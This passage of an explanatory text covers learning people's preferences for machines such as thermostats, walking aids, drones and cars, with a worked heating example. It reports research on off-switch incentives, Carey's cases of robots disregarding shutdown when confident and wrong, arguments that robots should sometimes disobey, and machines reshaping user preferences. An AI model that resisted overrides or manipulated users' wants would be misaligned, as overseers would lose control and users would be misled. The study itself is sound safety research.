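The heated room has one situation and two actions. Suppose β = 1, the permitted loss ε is 20 cents, δ is 5%, and γ is close to 0 because each evening is separate. The limit is then about 21,400 evenings, or more than 140 winters, and it grows with the square of the number of situations. In practice, ten evenings could be enough. Heating at €1 would lose at least 20 cents if θ were below 0.4. If the ten evenings give an estimate of θ = 1 with a standard error of 0.36, the probability of that is just under 5%. The guarantee shows that the method doesn't get stuck, but it doesn't help in planning how many demonstrations to request.

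The experiments give a better idea of typical performance. In a grid of 100 squares with only two starting points, a version of PAC-EIG that gave more weight to the squares the machine was likely to visit found a policy with no loss within 50 single-step demonstrations. The unweighted version did about as well as older methods. In a smaller grid where the machine could start anywhere, an older method that looked for high-risk situations roughly matched both of Bajgar and colleagues' approaches. All the demonstrators were simulated and followed the Boltzmann rule with the assumed value of β. If the rule describes a real person badly, the program could request the wrong demonstrations as well as misinterpret the ones it receives.

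### Learning how the body responds

With a walking aid, the program has to learn about the user's body as well as their preferences. The engineer controls settings such as the timing of the assistance, but the user cares about the results, which might include effort or stability, and the same setting can produce different results in different people.

For example, in a room with a draughty window, a thermostat setting of 22 °C might produce 21 °C. A controller that learns only that the occupant likes the 22 °C setting will overheat the room once somebody repairs the window. It can choose the right setting before and after the repair if it separately learns how settings affect the temperature and that the occupant likes 21 °C.

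*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) proposes SFIHILO, a method that learns both relationships together. In each round, the user tries a new setting, sensors measure the results, and the user says whether it was better than the previous one. One model uses these trials to predict results from settings, and another estimates the reward for each combination of results. The program then picks the next setting that would most help it predict the user's closest choices. At the end, it can calculate the best setting without further trials.

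They tested SFIHILO on 30 simulated users, each with eight measured results that affected their preferences. The aim was to predict the user's choice between two sets of results with no more than 10% errors:

| How the program chose settings | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| By information gain about the reward alone | 563 |
| By SFIHILO's rule | 413 |

At two minutes per comparison, SFIHILO would take a user nearly 14 hours, 18 hours less than random choice. Much of this time goes into distinguishing options the user likes almost equally. When the test left out the closest pairs, about 50 comparisons, or an hour and 40 minutes, were enough.

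By contrast, the hip-exoskeleton users who adjusted the timing themselves needed about eleven minutes. They were choosing only two numbers, but self-adjustment is probably also the better option for anyone who just needs a comfortable setting for one device. Learning a reward function becomes worth the effort when the device or its limits change. Park and Collins tested this by restricting half of the control settings in 210 different ways. On average, SFIHILO's choices came closest to the best reward available under each restriction, but only after 1,000 comparisons, which would take a real user 33 hours.

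In the simulations, leaving out a feature that users cared about sharply increased the errors, while adding irrelevant features did only modest harm. Engineers should therefore include any feature that might plausibly matter. Suggesting features is a safer job for a language model than estimating θ, because an unnecessary suggestion does little harm and a good one may supply an important feature that the engineers missed.

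Park and Collins have not yet tested SFIHILO on people. Their simulated users gradually got used to the device, as real users do, and the program accounted for this by giving more weight to recent trials. But the simulated users' preferences did not change, and the users did not get tired.

### Letting people state what matters

Some users can describe their preferences directly, especially experts with a specific task. Ray and colleagues tested their drone tool with ten public-safety experts, who planned a search for a missing backpacker across 39 square kilometres of Colorado wilderness. The experts could mark places to visit or avoid, outline areas on a map, give instructions such as "go north of the field" and say which features took priority. The program used these inputs to infer weights for trails, streams, buildings and other features, then calculated how valuable it would be to search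 each part of the map.

The method treated each marked point as a noisy choice, using the same formula as the Boltzmann rule for two actions, and allowed a 10% chance that the expert had meant the opposite. Anything the expert named as a priority started with a high weight. For comparison, Ray and colleagues ran Abbeel and Ng's IRL method on flight paths the same experts drew on the map.

| Measure of agreement with the expert | Mixed inputs | IRL | p |
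|---|---|---|---|
| Features the expert listed freely | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| The expert's ranking of given features | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Choices between pairs of routes | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Value given to the expert's own best route | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
| Error in the value of 21 places (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |

The mixed inputs matched or beat IRL on average for every measure, but most of the differences were small or uncertain. The clearest difference was for the 21 places. Some of that advantage could have come from the way the error was calculated, because it was divided by the variance that each program assigned to its own estimate. A program that assigned a higher variance got a lower error for the same mistake.

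The tool was also quicker, taking 1.7 seconds instead of 14, and used 1.6% as many map points. The number of points is a poor measure of the experts' effort, though, because one finger stroke can draw a path made of many points. One expert marked 190 places and added nine instructions, while another marked six and added one. The IRL program learned from drawn paths, not real flights, so the study compares two ways of stating preferences and doesn't show how either compares with observation.

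The experts gave the tool an average usability score of 73 out of 100, where 68 is typical. They were least positive about their own confidence in using it. When they listed what mattered to them, they often mentioned peaks and ridges, which the program could not represent. This gap would probably have been harder to see in a record of their flights.

For the heated room, the direct question is how much the occupant would pay for two extra degrees this evening. An answer of €2 implies θ = 1. If such answers are typically wrong by 0.3 in θ, one question is worth as much as the records from other homes. The precisions add up if the errors are independent:

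11.1 (other homes) + 11.1 (one answer) + 7.9 (ten evenings) = 30.1.

The standard error is then 0.18, which observation alone would need 38 evenings to reach. But occupants don't have to pay the amount they state, and those who want to seem thrifty may understate what they would pay. If most people do this, asking more of them won't correct the error, but comparing their answers with their later behaviour could.

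### When watching is not enough

Asking the occupant a question is worthwhile when the answer could change what the controller does. After ten evenings and with the population prior, the controller estimates θ as 0.88 with a standard error of 0.23. When heating costs €1, it will heat the room. This decision has about a 5% chance of being wrong, but the expected loss is only 1 cent an evening, so a perfect answer would save the occupant less than €1.50 over a winter of 150 evenings. When heating costs €2, the controller will leave the room at 19 °C, with a 30% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of 9 cents an evening. A perfect answer is then worth up to €13 a winter, which justifies one or two questions but not a long series of them.

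If the controller can wait, observing more evenings may provide the same answer without bothering anyone. But more observation can't separate a preference for warmth from a concern about cost if the price never changes, and it may take years if the hazard that matters most is rare. In these cases, the engineer should include a question, a comparison or a requested demonstration from the start.

The calculation can fail for the people who most need the controller to ask. At €3, the calculated value of a perfect answer is less than a tenth of a cent an evening, because the prior makes a θ above 1.5 very unlikely, but the occupant with θ = 2 loses €1 an evening. A simple safeguard is to check how surprising the record is. Only about 4% of ten-evening records from the company's population would show the heat raised every time, so a controller that sees this should ask the occupant about higher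 prices before it relies on the average of other homes.

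## Controlling a machine with an uncertain estimate

After the original five evenings, the controller gave θ = 1 a probability of 0.953 and θ = 0 a probability of 0.047. It must still decide whether to heat the room tonight. It can act on the most probable value of θ, act on the average over the posterior, or use a cautious bound, judging each action by how badly it might turn out.

At €1, the best guess and the average lead to the same action. Heating is worth €1 if θ = 1, and 2 × 0.953 − 1, or about €0.91, on average. They can disagree when the less likely value of θ would make a mistake expensive. With a prior of nine to one against θ = 1, the same evenings gave it a probability of only 0.69. If the price is now €1.50, the best guess makes heating worth 50 cents. But if θ = 0, heating wastes the whole €1.50, so on average it is worth

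0.69 × 0.50 − 0.31 × 1.50 = −0.12,

and the controller should leave the room at 19 °C.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a machine that can learn nothing more about the reward should act on its average estimate of it. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, an action's average score over all the possible weights equals its score under the average weights, so the machine has to compute only one plan.

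The average depends on the assumed rationality parameter β, which determines how far the record moves the posterior away from the prior. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that the weights that best fit the record lead to the same actions whatever β the program assumes, because a wrong β multiplies all of those weights by the same number and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. This result does not apply to the heated room, where the weight on cost is fixed at 1. Assuming β = 0.5 instead of 1 would raise the best-fitting θ from 1.19 to 1.89 and reverse the decision at €3.

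Neither rule gives extra weight to how bad the unlikely cases are. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances the average reward against the conditional value at risk, which is the average result over the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of the posterior. For heating at €1, the worst 10% contains slightly more of θ = 1 than of θ = 0, and the average result is a gain of about 5 cents. The worst 5% is almost all θ = 0, and the average result is a loss of about 90 cents. A controller that optimized only for the worst 5% would therefore leave the room cold, even with a 95% probability that the occupant wants it warm. The 2020 method performed better overall than earlier methods that considered only the worst case or ignored risk. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous states and actions, which a car would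 need.

An engineer has to decide what counts as a loss. The calculation above gives an unheated evening a reward of zero, so leaving the heating off never counts as a loss, even though an occupant with θ = 1 misses €1 worth of comfort. A controller that is cautious in this sense limits the risk of wasting the occupant's money on heating, but not the risk of leaving them cold.

### When a question is worth asking

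If the controller knew θ for certain, it would heat the room only when θ = 1. At €1, this would be worth an average of 0.953 × 1 + 0.047 × 0 = €0.953 an evening. Heating without asking is worth an average of 0.953 × 1 + 0.047 × (−1) = €0.906. Perfect information is therefore worth €0.047 an evening, so a question that costs the occupant €0.10 in time and annoyance isn't worth asking.

At even odds, heating the room and leaving it alone are both worth zero on average, while perfect information would be worth 0.5 × 1 = €0.50, well above the cost of asking. In this example, the value of perfect information in euros equals the probability of the less likely θ, so the controller should ask when that probability is above 10%.

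The calculation covers one evening, which is right for a question about tonight's guests. If the question is about a lasting preference, the benefit of a reliable answer would outweigh the burden of asking by the third evening, provided the preference doesn't change.

### Letting the person overrule the machine

The controller can also announce that it is about to heat the room and let the occupant cancel, instead of asking first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues provide a framework for such decisions, called cooperative IRL or an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows θ. The robot always aims to increase the person's reward, and it learns θ to do so. A robot that watches someone make coffee therefore shouldn't learn to seek coffee for itself.

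An override is useful to such a robot because it carries information about the reward the robot shares with the person. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off if the robot is unsure what the person wants and the person is somewhat rational. If the occupant cancels the heating whenever θ = 0 and never when θ = 1, letting them cancel is worth €0.953 an evening, compared with €0.906 for heating regardless. The gain is again €0.047, because the occupant's response reveals θ perfectly.

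A less reliable occupant weakens this incentive. If they follow the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1, they allow the heating 73.1% of the time when θ = 1 and 26.9% of the time when θ = 0. Letting them decide is worth

0.953 × 0.731 − 0.047 × 0.269 = €0.68,

which is less than the €0.91 from heating regardless. A cancellation would only lower the odds for θ = 1 from 20 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so the controller would treat it as a mistake. At even odds, deferring is worth €0.23 and both alternatives are worth nothing. The controller gains by deferring only while the probability of θ = 1 is between 27% and 73%.

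Assistance games also give people a reason to teach the robot. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, a person who ignores how the robot will respond makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

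This kind of cooperation can require the person to guess what the robot currently believes. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, drop the usual assumption that people have direct access to the robot's beliefs, and model them as estimating those beliefs from its actions. Their method fails if the person's choices are too random to distinguish one preference from another.

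Until recently, computation limited assistance games to very small problems. Earlier studies had about ten or fewer possible reward functions, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), whose own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let a person and an assistant each learn near-optimal policies over repeated interactions.

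### When the machine is confident and wrong

A robot that is confident in a wrong model loses its incentive to accept an override. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes a robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the occupant cancels the heating because the boiler wakes the baby. A controller with weights only for warmth and cost cannot represent that reason. If it is already confident that θ = 1, it will treat the cancellation as a mistake and disregard it.

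Milli and colleagues argue that a robot should sometimes disobey. If its model is correct, a robot that acts on the posterior average never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and it does better when people make mistakes. But in their simulations, robots whose models lacked features that mattered obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more, and still did better than one that always obeyed.

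They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks whether any reward weights would make each one the best action. If it often finds none, its model probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. It wouldn't help in the heated room, though. With only two actions, a high θ explains every "raise" and a low θ explains every "leave", so the controller would pass the test even though its model leaves out the baby.

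Carey's preferred remedy is a shutdown mechanism that works as long as one small, verified module is correct, even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. Carey finds difficulties with simple ways of achieving this, though. In a heating system, the module could be a manual switch that controls the boiler directly and that the learning software cannot cancel. However, the switch would also work when someone uses it mistakenly. Milli and colleagues point out that a car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

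### Safety limits outside the learned reward

Engineers can protect safety limits from errors in the reward function in the same way. A weighted reward trades everything against everything else, so a large enough saving in time can outweigh any fixed penalty for danger. The penalty itself may also be wrong, like the weights that made simulated drivers hit other cars on the German motorways. In the heated room, a controller that is sure of θ = 0 would never turn on the heating, even in a frost that could burst the pipes. The usual solution is to have the machine

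maximise the learned reward, subject to fixed limits,

such as a minimum temperature of 10 °C. The estimate of θ then affects only the choice among safe temperatures.

Karagulle and colleagues build the limits into how their program learns driving preferences. They write traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. A rule might require the car to eventually stop before a sign and stay there. Each drive gets a score that is positive if it obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. When several conditions must all hold, the program multiplies each condition's score by a learned weight and uses the lowest result as the drive's score.

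Because the weights are always positive, they cannot turn a negative score into a positive one. Suppose one drive stays 2 m/s under the speed limit and stops 1 m before a pedestrian crossing. Its score is the smaller of 2w₁ and w₂. A second drive stays 5 m/s under the limit but stops 10 cm too far forward, so its score is the smaller of 5w₁ and −0.1w₂. The first score is positive and the second is negative for every pair of weights. If someone prefers the second drive, which is illegal, the program can't learn that preference and instead fits as many of their other choices as it can.

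The eight participants each judged 50 pairs of drives per scenario. The table compares the method with a Bradley–Terry model, which applies the Boltzmann choice rule to pairs, and a support vector machine, a standard classifier. The last two columns show how often each method ranked a lawful drive above an unlawful one after training on one participant's choices at the stop sign.

| Method | Choices predicted, stop sign | Choices predicted, pedestrian | Lawful drive preferred, trained on lawful drives only | Lawful drive preferred, unlawful drives added to training |
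|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

The temporal-logic method predicted preferences about as well as the others, so its safety guarantee reduced accuracy little here. Its 100% result is mathematically guaranteed, whereas the classifier's 100% result might not hold for new kinds of violation. But the guarantee covers only the rules engineers wrote down, and Karagulle and colleagues had not yet used the learned scores to control a car.

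A fixed limit may not suit some people. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, note that some diners are comfortable with a serving robot a foot or two away, while others want more space. Their method keeps the task's cost function fixed and learns the safety limit from the direction of a person's corrections, such as "left" or "right", but not their size. Each correction rules out some of the possible limits. After a few tens of corrections, a robot arm learned to pour water safely. The method also reports failure if no limit of the assumed form fits, and a person can still use an emergency stop.

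In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) keep the safety limit fixed and personalise the warning, a force that a remote operator feels on the controls when the robot approaches an obstacle. The operator can replay a session and mark how strong the force should have been at a few moments, and the program adjusts when the force begins and how quickly it grows. The robot still carries out the operator's command, so the limit guides the operator but does not prevent a collision.

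### When the machine changes the preference

Guo and Jia (2023), in *Bilateral Adaptation of Longitudinal Control of Automated Vehicles and Human Drivers*, deliberately changed drivers' behavior while learning from it. Their simulated car learned a following distance from the driver's interventions, with a penalty for gaps shorter than half a second. If the driver tried to follow more closely than that, a red light came on and a siren sounded. An aggressive driver intervened for 70.03% of the first trip, 45.85% of the second and none of the third.

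The car's behaviour hardly changed between the second trip and the third, because it was already close to the limit. Guo and Jia attribute the final drop to the warnings and conclude that the driver had lost an over-aggressive habit. That may be true, but a driver who still wanted a shorter gap and was tired of the siren would also have stopped intervening. The experiment had only two drivers, one aggressive and one cautious, so it is weak evidence about drivers in general.

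A heating controller could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose it leaves the room at 19 °C all winter to save energy, and the occupant gets used to the cold, so that θ falls from 1 in December to 0.4 in March. With β = 1, the occupant would override it on 73% of evenings in December but only 45% in March. The controller would seem to have improved if the manufacturer judged it by how often it was overridden.

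*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change during the task, partly because of the machine's actions. It shows that existing methods can then reward the machine for influencing the person in questionable ways. The model also raises the question of which preferences the machine should serve. For example, heating at €1 is worth €1 by the occupant's December preferences but −€0.20 by their March preferences.

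One cautious rule allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person might have. This would rule out heating because of the March preferences, but would always allow the controller to do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) criticises the rule because in practice it would often lead to inaction.

They also argue that matching a snapshot of someone's preferences is not enough. People's short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values can conflict, and all of these change over time, partly through using the machine. A system that satisfies people's current wants could be respecting their choices or shaping what they want, and we can't tell which from their satisfaction.

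Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a machine may change a person over time. For example, it should not increase the conflict between someone's immediate wants and deeper commitments beyond a set tolerance, and the person should still endorse what happened in retrospect. The machine may have influenced that later judgment, so they also call for limits on manipulation. The proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and an engineer would still have to decide how to measure such conflict in a home. But even a simple heating controller could implement part of it by recording how its settings changed before θ did and asking the occupant whether they are happy with the change.

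### Several people sharing one system

When people share a room, a controller with good estimates of everyone's preferences must still decide whose to follow. Elmalaki's FaiR-IoT uses three layers of reinforcement learning for this. The first learns a preferred temperature setting for each person. The second adjusts how often the system acts for that person and how long it waits before judging the result, since people respond at different speeds. The third, the mediator, combines the settings in a weighted average. With settings of 72, 75 and 78 °F (about 22, 24 and 26 °C) and weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the system heats the house to 75 °F.

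In a simulated house with three occupants, the mediator first learned to maximise total comfort. It gave all the weight to the third occupant, probably because that person spent the most time at home. Elmalaki then made fairness half of its reward, measuring unfairness by the coefficient of variation of the weights:

unfairness = standard deviation of people's average weights / mean of those averages.

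Recent weights count more in each average. The result is zero if everyone always gets the same weight and 1.73 if one of three people always gets all of it. With this change, the mediator switched priority among the occupants over time. Unfairness fell by a factor of about 30 (1.5 orders of magnitude), but total comfort no longer reached its maximum. In a separate comparison, the personalised system scored 41.7% better on comfort than a fixed setting of 70 °F and 58.96% better than a fixed setting of 76 °F.

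These results support sharing control, but they do not show that the program can infer preferences from behaviour, because the simulation calculated each person's comfort from their activity and surroundings and gave it to the program. The fairness measure is also narrow because it compares how much weight people receive, not how comfortable they are, so someone could receive a fair share mostly while they are out.

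The obvious alternative, adding up everyone's rewards, would favour people who can afford to pay more for warmth, because θ is in euros. It would also give people a reason to exaggerate. If a controller averages two people's settings of 22 °C and 20 °C, the room will be at 21 °C. The first person can get 22 °C by asking for 24 °C.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to systems that serve several people, so strategic behaviour may make people's preferences harder to learn. The paper studies a game in which people first make choices for themselves, and a robot then maximises the sum of their rewards. Misleading the robot is less attractive in this game because people must first accept a worse choice for themselves. Someone who had to spend an evening at 24 °C to influence the controller would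 have less reason to pretend to prefer that temperature.

### When to fall back to a default

A posterior only compares its candidate values with one another, so it cannot show that all of them are wrong. Suppose the occupant raises the heat on 60 of 100 evenings at €1. The odds for θ = 1 against θ = 0 rise to e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1. But if θ were 1, the probability of the occupant raising the heat on 60 or fewer evenings would be about 0.003. The best-fitting value is 0.70, which leads to the opposite decision from θ = 1 at a price of €1.70.

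A controller should therefore check how likely the record is under its preferred explanation, and fall back to a default if that probability is very low. It should do the same when overrides increase sharply after an update, when it can't determine whose preferences apply, or when conditions are unlike any in the record. Ordinary uncertainty is not enough reason to fall back, because the controller can ask a question or choose an action that is good for every plausible θ. But if a wrong choice would be harmful and nobody is available to answer, the default is safer than a guess.

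What a machine does by default when its estimate is too uncertain should depend on the machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that a robot that loses confidence in its understanding of a situation would typically choose not to act. That suits a thermostat, which can hold the last temperature someone set by hand, within the safety limits. Not acting could be dangerous for a car in the fast lane or a walking aid halfway through a step. The car could instead leave a longer gap to the car ahead while it asks the driver to take over, and the walking aid could gradually reduce its assistance to a mild level the user has already tried.

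A heating controller can keep learning in manual mode, when its actions no longer affect the occupant's choices. It can return to automatic control once a revised model predicts those choices on evenings that were not used to fit it.
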